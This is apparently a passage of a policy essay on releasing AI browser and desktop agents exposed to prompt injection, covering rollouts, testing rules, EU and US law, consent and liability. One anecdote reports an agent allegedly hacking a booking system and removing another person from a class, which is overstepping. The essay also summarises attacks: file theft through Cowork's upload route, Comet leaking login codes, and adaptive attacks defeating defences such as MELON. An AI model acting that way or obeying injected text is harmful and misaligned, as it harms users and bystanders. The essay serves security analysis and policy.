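Restricting access makes more sense for Mythos Preview than it would for a browser agent. Anthropic was worried that users might misuse the model, so choosing them carefully kept out most potential attackers. People can attack a browser agent through the web pages and emails it reads, without having access to the agent themselves. A small pilot therefore limits how many users can be harmed but doesn't keep attackers out.

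Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of a judgement about that model, not because it had crossed a threshold set in advance. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy ties safety measures to what its models can do, but the system card states that the decision did not follow from that policy. Using judgement lets Anthropic deal with dangers it didn't foresee when it wrote the policy, and here it led to more caution than the policy required. However, outsiders can't predict when the company will judge differently.

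On 2 June Anthropic wrote that a general release of such abilities would need highly robust safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards that it considered strong enough. Anthropic and outside teams had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards in the weeks before the release. But Anthropic had not published a threshold, so nobody outside the company could tell which result had satisfied it.

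Anthropic also held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before allowing widespread use by its own staff, which began on 24 February. This was its first such review, and the model passed. Anthropic later found problems in its safety processes that emerged only once staff were using the model, so a short review before a small release can miss problems too.

### Being able to stop

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on 12 June, three days after its release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that a government order that day barred access by any foreign national. Anthropic could comply only by disabling Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5, for every customer. Both models returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*.

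A company that runs a model on its own servers can evidently stop it within hours, even when, as Anthropic put it, hundreds of millions of people have access. After a serious report, a company could suspend a browser agent, or only the agent's ability to act without asking. OpenClaw's developers can't do this, because each owner runs a separate copy. Stopping an agent can't recover data that an attacker has already taken, so it helps most when the developer acts on the first report.

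The suspension was the government's decision, though, not a planned safety gate, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. It considered the workaround narrow and no reason to recall a commercial product, and it argued that the same standard would halt nearly all new models across the industry. The two sides had no agreed threshold, so they argued about the standard after the model was in use.

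### A price is not a safety threshold

Companies often release an agent first to subscribers on an expensive plan. Perplexity did this with Comet, and Anthropic limited its Chrome extension to Max subscribers until December 2025, when it opened the extension to all paying users, according to Engadget's *Claude's Chrome plugin is now available to all paid users*. This limits the number of people at risk, but it also limits the load on the company's servers and gives people a reason to upgrade, so a company might do the same even if it had no security concerns.

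Charging for access selects for people who can pay, which has little to do with whether they can spot an attack or have little to lose. Someone who spends heavily on an AI subscription may well use it for work and have more valuable documents than average. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic also asked for testers without sensitive setups, which was a better filter. When it opened the extension to all Max subscribers, price was the only filter left, though Anthropic still advised users about which sites to avoid.

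Launching an agent on a paid tier can do little to limit access to it, as Claude Cowork shows. Anthropic launched Cowork for Max subscribers on 12 January 2026, and PromptArmor published its file-theft attack two days later. On 16 January, Anthropic extended Cowork to the cheaper Pro plan, according to the release notes.

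## Security testing required before release

In a staged rollout, the developer usually chooses the attacks, grades the results and decides whether to continue. A law could limit that control by requiring every agent to pass a security test before release. How much the law would protect users depends on its wording, because a company can satisfy a loosely worded rule with a test that almost any agent would pass.

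### An easy way to comply

Suppose a law requires developers to test agents for prompt injection and show that they are robust. A company collects 200 attacks that researchers published a year ago, many of which have since been included in its model's training data. It tries each attack once on the model alone, without the browser, the mailbox or any other part of the finished product. None of the attacks works, so the company files the result and releases the agent.

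The company has complied with the law but learned very little, because its test could not have revealed a flaw in the code around the model, such as ClaudeBleed, and did not include attackers who make repeated attempts.

An agent can pass or fail a security test depending on whether the limit applies to successful attack attempts or to the scenarios they break. Claude Opus 5's coding results from July 2026 would meet a limit of 1% of attempts succeeding, but repeated attempts broke about a third of the scenarios, so the same results would fail a limit of one scenario in ten.

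A rule has to settle at least six things if it is to prevent this.

| What the rule must settle | Easy to meet | Harder to meet |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The model alone | The complete agent, with the settings users will get |
| Attackers | Old attacks, one attempt each | A skilled team that knows the defences and has a month |
| Pass mark | "Robust", or a low average | No theft or payment without the user's approval in any agreed scenario |
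| Tester | The developer | A team that the regulator picks and the developer pays |
| Who sees the result | The developer | The regulator sees everything, and the public sees the method and the success rates |
| Retest | Never | After a new model, new powers or less need for approval |

The regulator should pick the testers because a firm that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to test less rigorously. The regulator should also leave working attacks out of the public report, since retraining often makes an attack succeed less often without stopping it.

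Developers could update their agents every week without repeating a month-long test each time if the full test applied only to changes that make an attack more likely to succeed or more harmful. For smaller updates, they could rerun automated attacks overnight. Security fixes shouldn't have to wait for either. Testers would still have a lot of work, though, because new models arrive every few months.

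Testing before release also makes users wait longer for the product. OpenAI closed its Atlas browser after less than ten months, so an extra month of testing would have taken up about a tenth of the product's life. For someone who has trouble using a mouse, a month without a browser agent is a significant loss. A developer can shorten the delay by starting security testing before the product is finished. The delay is easier to justify for an agent that can spend money than for one that only reads public pages.

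### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

The choice of attackers probably matters most. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

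In one method, a language model suggested changes to an attack text, a program measured how well each version worked, and the model then revised the best ones. The researchers also trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, used the target model's internal numbers to calculate changes to the attack text, and ran an online competition with more than 500 people. The table gives results for three defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks.

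| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so that the model can tell which parts to trust | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |

A regulator with a limit of 5% would have approved all three defences based on the fixed attacks and rejected the same defences based on the adaptive ones.

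Another result shows why testers should know how the defence works. A defence called MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, they probably came from something it read, so MELON blocks them. The automated search beat MELON 76% of the time when it was given no information about the second run. When it was given that information, it found text that affected the two runs differently, and its success rate rose to 95%. A developer can't count on keeping such a design secret for the life of a product.

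If a rule allowed only automated attacks, testing would also miss some weaknesses. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human competitors together succeeded in all of them. The comparison isn't quite fair to the automated search, since hundreds of people were competing, but a popular agent will also have many people looking for its weaknesses.

These rates don't predict how often criminals would succeed. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take, so they assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. When attacking filters, they also used the filter's scores for how suspicious each attempt looked, which a criminal usually can't see. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

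They also accept that no test can prove a defence secure. At most, testers can try hard to break it and fail. A pass is therefore no guarantee, but a test is still worth having, because if a competent team empties the test mailbox on its first morning, the regulator knows the defence is not secure.

### What the EU will require of products

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. Most of them take effect on 11 December 2027. From then on, a manufacturer must assess a product's risks before selling it, sell it "without known exploitable vulnerabilities" and give it secure default settings. The manufacturer must also test the product regularly, repair flaws without delay and publish a contact address for reporting them, which many of the AI companies that Piao and colleagues studied did not have.

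The Act requires the tests to be "effective" but doesn't specify the attackers or a success rate, so it leaves most of the questions in the first table open. The manufacturer keeps the results in its technical file, which regulators can demand to see but the public can't.

The Act also leaves unclear how its ban on known vulnerabilities applies to prompt injection. It calls a vulnerability exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions". A strict reading might keep every current browser agent off the market, because their developers know that some injections work. But the ban applies only "where applicable", based on the manufacturer's own risk assessment, and the Act's general standard is security appropriate to the risks. Regulators are more likely to use the ban against specific flaws, such as the upload route that Anthropic knew about before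 it launched Claude Cowork, than against prompt injection in general.

The European Commission published guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026. The guidance isn't binding, but Jones Day (2026), a law firm, expects regulators to use it to interpret the rules consistently. According to another firm, Addleshaw Goddard, the guidance confirms that the Act covers apps and browser extensions that people install, but not a service they reach only through a website, unless the service supports an installed product.

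Comet and Claude in Chrome are therefore covered. An agent that runs on a company's servers and appears on a web page may not be, even if it reads the same mailbox and can do the same damage. For an installed agent, the Act also covers the servers it needs if the manufacturer is responsible for their software. The Act excludes cloud services that someone else developed independently, so a company that rents its model from another developer might argue that the rules don't cover the model, the part that an injection manipulates. The company would still have to consider the risk of injection in its own assessment.

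### Betas, free software and updates

The Act has an exception for unfinished software. A company may release it for a limited time to test it, even if it breaks the rules, as long as a visible sign states that it doesn't comply and will be available only for testing. The company should first assess the risks and follow the security requirements as far as possible.

Companies could use this as a loophole for research previews, because the Act sets no maximum number of days. Claude in Chrome, for example, took a year to go from its first pilot to general release. However, it would be hard to argue that an agent is available only for testing when every paying subscriber can use it for work. And few companies will want to label a product they advertise as not complying with EU security law.

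Free software is exempt if nobody makes money from it. The version of OpenClaw that its volunteers give away would probably be exempt, but versions that companies sell in the EU would not. A foundation that supports free software intended for commercial use has lighter duties and faces no fines.

There is a good case for this exemption, because a volunteer can't pay for a month of testing by expert attackers and might stop publishing if it were required. But OpenClaw had one maintainer when it became popular and soon had perhaps 300,000 users, so the developer's size was a poor guide to how many people were at risk. A testing rule could instead depend on the number of users and the agent's powers, with public money for projects that can't pay. The Act encourages governments to help small firms with testing, but doesn't guarantee funding for it.

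Under the Act's version of the retest rule, a manufacturer must treat an updated product as new and check it again if the update changes the product's purpose or increases its risks in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its first assessment. Ordinary security fixes don't trigger this requirement. Addleshaw Goddard says altered data flows and new external connections might.

Letting a browser agent act without asking would seem to qualify, unless the manufacturer had foreseen it. That exception is a weakness, because a company could list in its first assessment every power it might add and then claim that it foresaw them all.

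### Reporting attacks within 24 hours

One part of the Act, the duty to report attacks, already applies. Since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, a manufacturer that learns of an attacker exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send a fuller notice within 72 hours, and send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The duty also covers products that were already on sale.

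These reports could supply some of the missing evidence about real victims. The manufacturer has to report a flaw only when it has reliable evidence that a malicious actor used it without permission, so a criminal's use of Zenity's calendar invitation would count, while Zenity's attack on its own test accounts wouldn't. But the reports go to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, so the public may see little of them.

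A manufacturer also can't report an attack it never notices. From December 2027, products must record relevant internal activity unless the user opts out. If those records include the agent's tool calls, the landlord whose tenancy agreement went to a stranger would at least have some evidence to show an investigator.

### The AI Act and American law

The EU's AI Act requires adversarial testing of models rather than agents. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to attack their own models and document the results, to find and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms to public health, safety or society. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026.

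One European law requires developers to test their models by attacking them. A developer could meet this duty by testing whether its model helps people make weapons, without checking whether a hidden instruction in an email can make the agent empty someone's mailbox. Another European law requires tests of the product but doesn't say how rigorous they must be. Neither law clearly requires a skilled team to attack the complete agent before release.

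California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is also mainly about models and very large harms. It requires the biggest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from one incident. The theft of a tenancy agreement is far below that threshold. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers about security, which gives a company a reason to be truthful about its agent's weaknesses but doesn't require the agent to pass a security test before release.

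### Government testers without legal powers

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test AI systems by agreement with their developers. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT agent. An attacker who combined them with an injection could take over the computer the agent was using and act as the user on any site where the user was logged in. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of being told about them.

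CAISI had early access to the agent but attacked the released version. Outside red teamers had already tested the product, and OpenAI had fixed the problems they found. This is good evidence that a second team with different skills is worth having and should start before launch.

The American institute had also found that a fixed test can be misleading, months before Nasr and colleagues published. In January 2025, working with British testers, it reported that the strongest standard attack on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 11% of the time. New attacks designed for that agent succeeded 81% of the time.

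When testing is voluntary, a developer can decline it, give testers too little time or release the agent whatever they find. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which began work on standards for agents in early 2026 by asking the public for advice on securing agents. NIST's standards are voluntary too, but a legislature could base a testing requirement on them instead of writing its own standards.

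### A hundred agents scored on paper

For now, outsiders comparing released agents must rely mostly on public documents. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (AIRQ; Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) scored 100 agents on how easily an attacker could compromise them, how much damage would follow and how good their defences were. Most were products that businesses use, but the 100 included browser, desktop and coding agents.

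| Group | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Widely exposed to attack, weak defences | 40% |
| Less exposed, strong defences | 33% |
| Less exposed, weak defences | 16% |
| Widely exposed to attack, strong defences | 11% |

Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) wrongly reported that only 11% of the agents "survive a single hostile document". According to Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*, the scores are based on sources such as vendors' documentation, published flaws and other people's research; nobody sent the agents any documents. The 11% also leaves out the 33% of agents that had strong defences and less exposure, so 44% had strong defences by AIRQ's measure.

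AIRQ found that outsiders can check little about an agent's defences. Only 17% of the credit it gave for defences rested on public evidence such as research or open code. It also found almost no relation between a company's security certificates and its agent's defences other than monitoring. A law that accepted such certificates in place of a test would therefore cover the company's procedures but not its product.

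Coding agents and desktop agents were the most exposed and had the weakest defences. Neither is on the Cyber Resilience Act's list of products that need a stricter assessment, although browsers are.

The overall AIRQ score would make a bad pass mark. It multiplies the damage an agent could do by a factor that depends on its exposure (A) and its defences (D):

score = damage × (A × D/7 + 5) / (A + 5)

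When D is 7, the factor equals 1. An agent with a damage rating of 8 then scores 8, which AIRQ labels "minimal risk", while an equally defended agent with a damage rating of 4 scores 4, which it labels "medium risk". The formula is designed to reward powerful agents with good defences, but a user would reasonably expect the agent that can do less damage to be safer.

Published attacks also raise an agent's exposure rating, so a product that researchers have studied closely can look worse than one they ignored. Neelou and colleagues warn about this and advise treating a clean record as a sign that nobody has looked. *AIRQ* (2026) calls itself independent, but Adversa AI, the security company that led it, has a commercial interest in the subject and announced it on a site that invites visitors to book a demo. The published scoring rules at least let others dispute a score, which isn't possible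 with most vendors' internal tests.

### Safe settings and known flaws

A simpler law could require developers to ship agents with safe default settings and to fix the flaws they know about. It wouldn't need to set a passing score on a security test. An inspector could install the agent and check whether it runs in a sandbox, asks the user before sending files to a stranger, and encrypts saved passwords. The inspector could then request the list of reported flaws and check that attacks using those flaws no longer work.

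Such a law would have required fixes in several of the worst cases. Anthropic would have had to close Cowork's upload route before launch, and Google would have had to fix the leaks that Antigravity inherited from Windsurf. OpenClaw would have had to turn on its sandbox and reject one-letter passwords. These fixes cost far less than a month of expert attacks, so the rule would be easier on small developers. Neelou and colleagues found that across the market, protective settings often come switched off or cost extra.

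Safe defaults make an agent slower and more annoying to use, so each company has a reason to relax them before its rivals do. A law that applied to every company would remove some of that pressure, but it couldn't stop users from turning the protections off. AIRQ gives little credit for an approval step that one click on "always allow" can disable permanently, and a law could address the same weakness by requiring such permissions to expire.

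The simpler law would have been less effective against new attacks. When Comet launched, nobody had reported that a Reddit comment could make it give away a login code. A default that made the agent ask before posting anything might have stopped the theft, if the user had read the request carefully. A strong team might have found the attack before launch, but Brave's attack still worked after Trail of Bits had already attacked Comet.

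If companies have to repair only the flaws they know about, they also have an incentive not to look for flaws, or to close an awkward report as "informative" or "intended behaviour". The law would have to count a flaw as known once someone has reported an attack that works, however the company labels the report. It would also need to require some testing, so that a company couldn't avoid finding flaws by never attacking its own agent.

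## Is it right to test agents on the public?

The law requires little security testing of agents before release, so developers mostly decide for themselves how much risk to pass on to users. Whether they are right to release an agent with a security flaw depends a good deal on whether anyone had already told them about it.

### The case for releasing

The strongest argument for public release goes roughly like this:

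1. Some weaknesses appear only in real use.
2. Users gain from the product.
3. Delay has costs. People go without the agent, and the developer learns about its weaknesses later.
4. Prompt injection may never be fully solved, so a developer that waits for a full solution may wait for ever.
5. Therefore, a developer may release an agent that still has weaknesses and repair them as they come to light.

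The conclusion is hard to deny, partly because it only justifies releasing an agent to somebody at some point. To justify releasing one to everyone today, developers would also have to show that they had already learned what they could by safer means.

The best support for the first premise is *Society as a laboratory*, by the German sociologists Krohn and Weyer (1994), which argues that putting a technology to use always produces knowledge that nobody could have gained otherwise, because a laboratory leaves out most of the world. In 1975, for example, a candle used to look for leaks started a serious fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in the United States. A major study of reactor safety published the year before had left out the possibility that burning cable insulation could set off a major accident. Once investigators knew that candles were a danger, simulated tests revealed unexpected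 faults in almost every American reactor.

It took an accident to raise the question, but engineers could then answer it with tests. As with the candle, someone had to think of Comet posting login codes on Reddit before anyone could test for it. But Anthropic already had Rehberger's report of the upload route in Claude Cowork, so it didn't need customers to test that route.

Krohn and Weyer also describe a company that ignored a warning. In 1957 the German firm Boehringer wrote to the makers of certain weedkillers, warning that their products could contain dioxin, an extremely poisonous by-product, and explaining how to reduce it. Dow, an American manufacturer, filed the letter and forgot about it. Production by the old method grew, and by 1962 customers were reporting a skin disease that dioxin causes. The harm was far worse than any known harm from agents. But scientists kept learning about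 dioxin from the people it harmed, so a release can be informative without being justified.

The second premise is true of at least some agents. On the day Cowork came out, Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, described asking it which of his unpublished blog drafts were nearly ready. It found 46 recent drafts, ran 44 searches to see which he had already published, and gave him a useful answer. This kind of benefit favours releasing an agent with unknown flaws, since nobody can fix those before release. Once a flaw has been reported, the developer can choose between releasing the flawed agent now and a repaired one later. Rehberger's proposed fix, which let the sandbox communicate only with the user's own account, would barely have affected users.

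Waiting for a reported flaw to be repaired also has an end, whereas a search for unknown flaws can continue until someone decides to stop. Repairs can be slow, and Comet's took 114 days after Zenity showed that it would hand over files, but the developer can release the agent without the affected feature in the meantime. A company may lose customers to a faster rival, but that is not a reason for its users to accept more risk.

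On the fourth premise, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in August 2025, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison 2025). If that is still true, a rule against releasing any agent vulnerable to prompt injection would amount to a ban on agents. But closing Cowork's upload route did not require solving prompt injection. And if the danger is permanent, that is as good a reason to give agents fewer powers as to release them without waiting for a fix.

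The argument therefore works fairly well for flaws that a serious search has missed and for a low remaining rate of successful injections, but not for a serious flaw that someone has reported and the developer could fix. Developers reasonably ship software with trivial known faults, but a flaw that lets attackers steal files isn't trivial.

### What a warning can do

Anthropic warned Cowork's first users about prompt injection, and its help page advised them to keep the agent away from sensitive files and to "monitor Claude for suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". A defender of public release might answer that these users chose to go ahead despite the warnings. Willison thought the warnings were honest, but he did not think it was fair to ask people who aren't programmers to watch for signs of prompt injection.

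PromptArmor agreed with him. In the attack it demonstrated, the hostile text was invisible, and users could see the command that stole the file only if they expanded a block labelled "Running command". Anthropic itself says in its safety advice for Claude in Chrome that an innocent-looking email or to-do list may contain invisible instructions.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, measured how often people notice when an AI agent misbehaves. They recruited 303 people to do realistic tasks with an agent, such as picking the best job applicant or answering mail, without telling them the study was about security. The researchers had rigged the agents so that one followed instructions hidden in a CV, and another leaked private information in an automatic reply and then deleted the evidence. Afterwards they asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual.

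People noticed something 8.6% of the time when they were given a single notice at the start, the kind of warning most products give. A small reminder beside every reply raised this to 20%, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25%. These figures are generous because they count "unsure" as noticing. Only 2.7% of participants correctly identified an attack. Technical experts did slightly worse than everyone else under all three kinds of warning.

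People might check more carefully when their own money is at stake than they did in a paid online study. But nearly nine in ten participants had a degree and about half used AI every day, so the general public might do worse. The 25% figure also depends on the software warning users at the right time. If a developer's software could reliably recognise an attack, blocking it would be better than asking the user about it.

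Developers can reasonably reply that consent has never required people to spot the danger themselves. A patient can consent to an operation without being able to tell whether the surgeon is making a mistake, as long as the patient knows roughly how likely harm is and how bad it could be. By that standard, Anthropic's announcement of its Chrome pilot, which gave the 11.2% attack success rate, informed people much better than a statement that some risk remains would have.

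This reply seems right, but it doesn't justify telling users to watch for suspicious actions, since surgeons don't ask patients to watch for slips. It also doesn't cover flaws that have already been reported. A general warning about prompt injection would not have told Cowork's users that a researcher had already shown how to send files to a stranger's account, and someone who accepts the general risk might well refuse the specific one. A company may not want to describe an unfixed flaw to millions of people, some of them criminals. But then its users haven't consented to the flaw, and the company should fix it or leave the feature out.

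### People who never agreed

A landlord who connects an agent to her mailbox also exposes her tenants, who never saw a warning, because an inbox consists largely of other people's messages. Willison describes an attack on the email program Superhuman, whose AI leaked emails when asked to summarise recent mail. When PromptArmor attacked Cowork running on the stronger Opus 4.5 model, the stolen file contained customer records.

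Agents can also harm bystanders when no attacker is involved. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) mentions an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class.

Anyone who sends an email already takes a chance on the recipient, who might forward it or fall for a phishing message. An agent that reads the recipient's mail adds to that risk. A tenant who writes to a landlord can form some opinion of whether the landlord is careful, but has no way of knowing that software now reads the landlord's mail and may obey strangers, and can't opt out.

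The companies' contracts don't address this problem. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, users promise that they have all the permissions needed for Anthropic to process what they submit. If that covers the mail an agent reads, the landlord has in effect promised that she has every tenant's permission, though she has almost certainly not asked any of them.

Asking everyone isn't practical, though, which is one reason van de Poel (2015) argues in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* that informed consent is too narrow a test for new technology. It may be impossible to identify everyone a technology will affect, and requiring all of them to agree would give each person a veto, however large the benefit to everyone else. The information people would need may also not exist yet. He instead proposes approval by a democratically legitimate body, with protections for individuals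 so that the majority can't simply sacrifice them.

For agents, that would mean some public authority deciding what risk to bystanders is acceptable. Until one does, a developer can at least limit what a hijacked agent can do with other people's messages, for example by requiring the user's approval before the agent forwards anything to an address the user has never written to.

### Unpaid testers and willing ones

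Outside researchers found most of the published flaws in consumer agents, often without pay. Several things make this fairer. The researchers test knowingly, they attack their own test accounts, and many work for companies that gain customers from the publicity. Some developers also pay bounties. It is less fair when a developer relies on outsiders in place of testers it could have hired, and even less fair when it closes their reports of working attacks without a fix. Researchers who work for free can reasonably expect a place to send reports, a prompt answer and a repair. Over a third of the AI companies that Piao and colleagues checked had no place to send reports.

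Users differ in how freely they take part. Someone who joins a waiting list for an experiment after reading how often attacks succeed is fully a volunteer, but someone who finds an agent in a new tab of an application they already pay for is much less so. Payment makes little difference, because people can want a product enough to subscribe without understanding its risks.

OpenClaw's users had to seek it out and install it, but that may not amount to volunteering, because many of them may not understand the risks. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) describes a growing group of students and office workers who lack the expertise to recognise an attack or respond to one. Zheng, Tan and Lin wrote a plain guide for these users and made an add-on that changes the main security settings automatically, which suggests that OpenClaw's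 developers could have shipped many of those settings switched on.

### Conditions for an acceptable experiment

Van de Poel treats the introduction of any technology with little operating experience as an experiment on society. He derived 16 conditions from the principles that govern medical research on people: avoid harm, do good, respect autonomy, and be just. The table applies the conditions that matter most for agents to OpenAI's launch of Atlas and Anthropic's first Chrome pilot.

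| Condition | Atlas, October 2025 | Claude for Chrome pilot, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No safer way to learn | Doubtful: OpenAI's own automated attacker found a new class of injection two months later | Partly met: Anthropic ran 123 test attacks first, and wanted to see how people really browse |
| Monitoring | OpenAI looks for attacks, but outsiders can't judge how well | Easier with 1,000 users, but outsiders can't judge it either |
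| Power to stop | Yes, but with no stated result that would trigger it | The same |
| Containment of risk | Browsing without logged-in accounts was optional | Financial sites blocked; agent asked before purchases by default |
| Gradual scaling | Worldwide on the first day, with agent mode for paying users | 1,000 users, then 10,000 three weeks later |
| Users informed | Told that precautions would not remove every risk | Told the attack success rate |
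| Approval by a democratically legitimate body | No | No |
| Fair distribution of risk | No selection of users; bystanders exposed | Sought users without sensitive data; bystanders exposed |

Anthropic's pilot does clearly better than OpenAI's release on containment, scaling and information. According to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*, Anthropic also acknowledged that it needed to fix some vulnerabilities before general release. OpenAI had left itself no later stage for such fixes. Anthropic's advantage shrank once it opened the extension to every paying subscriber.

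Van de Poel warns against using his conditions as a checklist, so adding up the rows would be a mistake. He means them as duties that hold unless a stronger moral reason overrides them. The first condition probably deserves the most weight here, because developers can learn so much about prompt injection from invented mailboxes and hired attackers. A company that skips those tests can't justify experimenting on its customers by the value of what it learns from them.

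Monitoring is almost as important. Krohn and Weyer call something an experiment only if it includes hypotheses, arrangements for observing the effects, and an organised research process. Without those, they would speak of "hazardous evolutionary changes". That description fits a release whose developer can't tell when users' agents have been hijacked. Such a developer exposes users to the risk of an experiment but loses much of the knowledge that was supposed to justify it.

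The conditions should also become stricter as agents act more independently. *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* (Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues, 2025) applies the 16 conditions to AI in schools. It recommends step-by-step testing for software that a teacher supervises, and would require it once the teacher hands oversight to the software. From that level on, it says researchers should also ask users about problems instead of waiting for complaints. On this view, letting a browser agent act without asking permission is a new experiment, even if the number of users stays the same.

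### Drug trials and car recalls

*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* has prompted others to ask why society treats technology so much more casually than medicine. The philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) compares the launch of the iPhone with the launch of a new cancer drug, which would have needed about a decade of trials. The comparison suits agents in several ways. Drug trials start small, participants know they are in one, and people outside the company decide whether a trial may go ahead.

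The analogy with drug trials suggests a standard for agent developers that is too strict in some ways and too lenient in another. It is too strict because developers can change a faulty agent for every user overnight, while nobody can take back a dose. An agent may also get a new model every few months, so a decade of trials would test something long obsolete. The standard is too lenient because a drug company must eventually test its drug on people, since nothing else reliably shows what it does to them. An agent developer can have skilled attackers target a mailbox of invented messages without hurting anyone.

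Drug trials are also better at predicting what will happen after general release. A tumour can become resistant to a drug during the trial, but a criminal may well hold off attacking an agent until it has enough users to be worth attacking. The side effects of a cancer drug also fall mainly on the patient, who agreed to take it, whereas an attack on an agent can harm people who have written to its user and never agreed to the test.

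Car recalls are a better model for handling reported flaws. When a manufacturer learns of a dangerous defect, people expect it to tell the owners and pay for the repair. Few would accept being told to watch for signs of brake failure instead. Repairs are easier for agent developers in one way, since they can often send them out remotely.

But retraining a model usually makes an attack rarer without ruling it out, whereas a mechanic can replace a recalled car's faulty brake completely. Neither fix undoes past harm, which is a bigger limitation for agents because the thief keeps any stolen files and the victim may never learn of the theft. Attackers can also study the announcement of a fix to find agents that still have the flaw, a risk that doesn't arise with faulty brakes.

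### Who pays when an agent is hijacked

Van de Poel's last condition is that harm should be reversible or, if it isn't, that victims should receive compensation. The consumer contracts offer very little compensation. Anthropic's terms make the user responsible for all "Actions", meaning whatever the service does on the user's behalf. ConductAtlas quotes the clause that caps the company's total liability at $100 or what the user paid in the previous six months, whichever is greater.

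Suppose the landlord pays $20 a month and her agent obeys one of the hidden instructions Unit 42 found, an instruction to send $5,000 to a stranger. Under the cap, she could recover at most $120, while someone on the $200 plan could recover up to $1,200.

Other companies' terms are similar. Loyal Agents (2026), a project that wants AI providers to accept duties of loyalty to their users, reviewed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. All four put the risk on the user, and paying for a better plan made no material difference. Google capped its liability at the greater of $200 and 12 months' fees, and xAI at the greater of $100 and the fees paid. Businesses don't necessarily get much better terms. Barry reports in *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print* that the major providers' business terms exclude consequential losses and typically cap damages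 at a year's fees.

A court might refuse to enforce such a cap, especially where consumer law is strong. The tenants never accepted the terms, so the cap would not normally bind them. They could sue the developer or the landlord. According to PYMNTS, a California law in force since January 2026 stops anyone who builds, adapts or uses an AI system from blaming the system in their defence. But the tenants would still have to show that somebody was at fault.

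How hard it is for victims to win compensation depends on the legal standard. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful. Under negligence, the victim has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to apply strict liability to AI makers under current law if they consider AI socially useful. Victims would then have to show fault in a company's testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and nobody has settled what reasonable care for an agent involves.

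Anat Lior of Drexel University is more hopeful for victims. She points out that a court can infer fault when a self-driving car runs a red light, without examining the software. An agent that sends a tenancy agreement to a stranger might justify the same inference, although a company could reply that some injections succeed however careful it is. That defence would be much weaker if a researcher had emailed the company about the flaw months before the theft, because the email would be some of the best evidence of negligence a victim could have. In the EU, a new product liability directive will make claims over defective commercial software easier from December 2026.

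The courts have given little guidance so far. The best-known dispute over a consumer agent concerns Perplexity, whose shopping agent logged in to people's Amazon accounts at their request. In March 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked the agent because Amazon had not agreed to the access, although the users had. The Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that on 5 August an appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under the federal anti-hacking law. That agent was doing what its users wanted, so the case doesn't settle who is liable when an agent follows a thief's instructions. The anti-hacking law also requires intent, and law firms quoted in the same article said no court had yet decided how to judge intent when a program causes the intrusion.

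Developers could offer compensation without waiting for the courts. Fortune (2026) describes research on a "guarantee gap" between safety techniques, which make failures less likely, and the enforceable promise users want before they hand over anything important. The researchers argue that people who can't limit their losses will sensibly give agents only low-risk tasks.

Such a promise should be cheap if agents are as secure as they appeared in the companies' recent tests. If one task in 100,000 ended in a theft of $500, covering the losses would cost half a cent per task, or 50 cents a month for someone who gives an agent 100 tasks a month. False claims would raise the cost, and victims would need logs to prove what their agent had done. Money also can't undo the leak of a medical file. But stolen money is easy to value, and a developer that finds even these losses too expensive to cover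 has a weak case for leaving the risk with its users.
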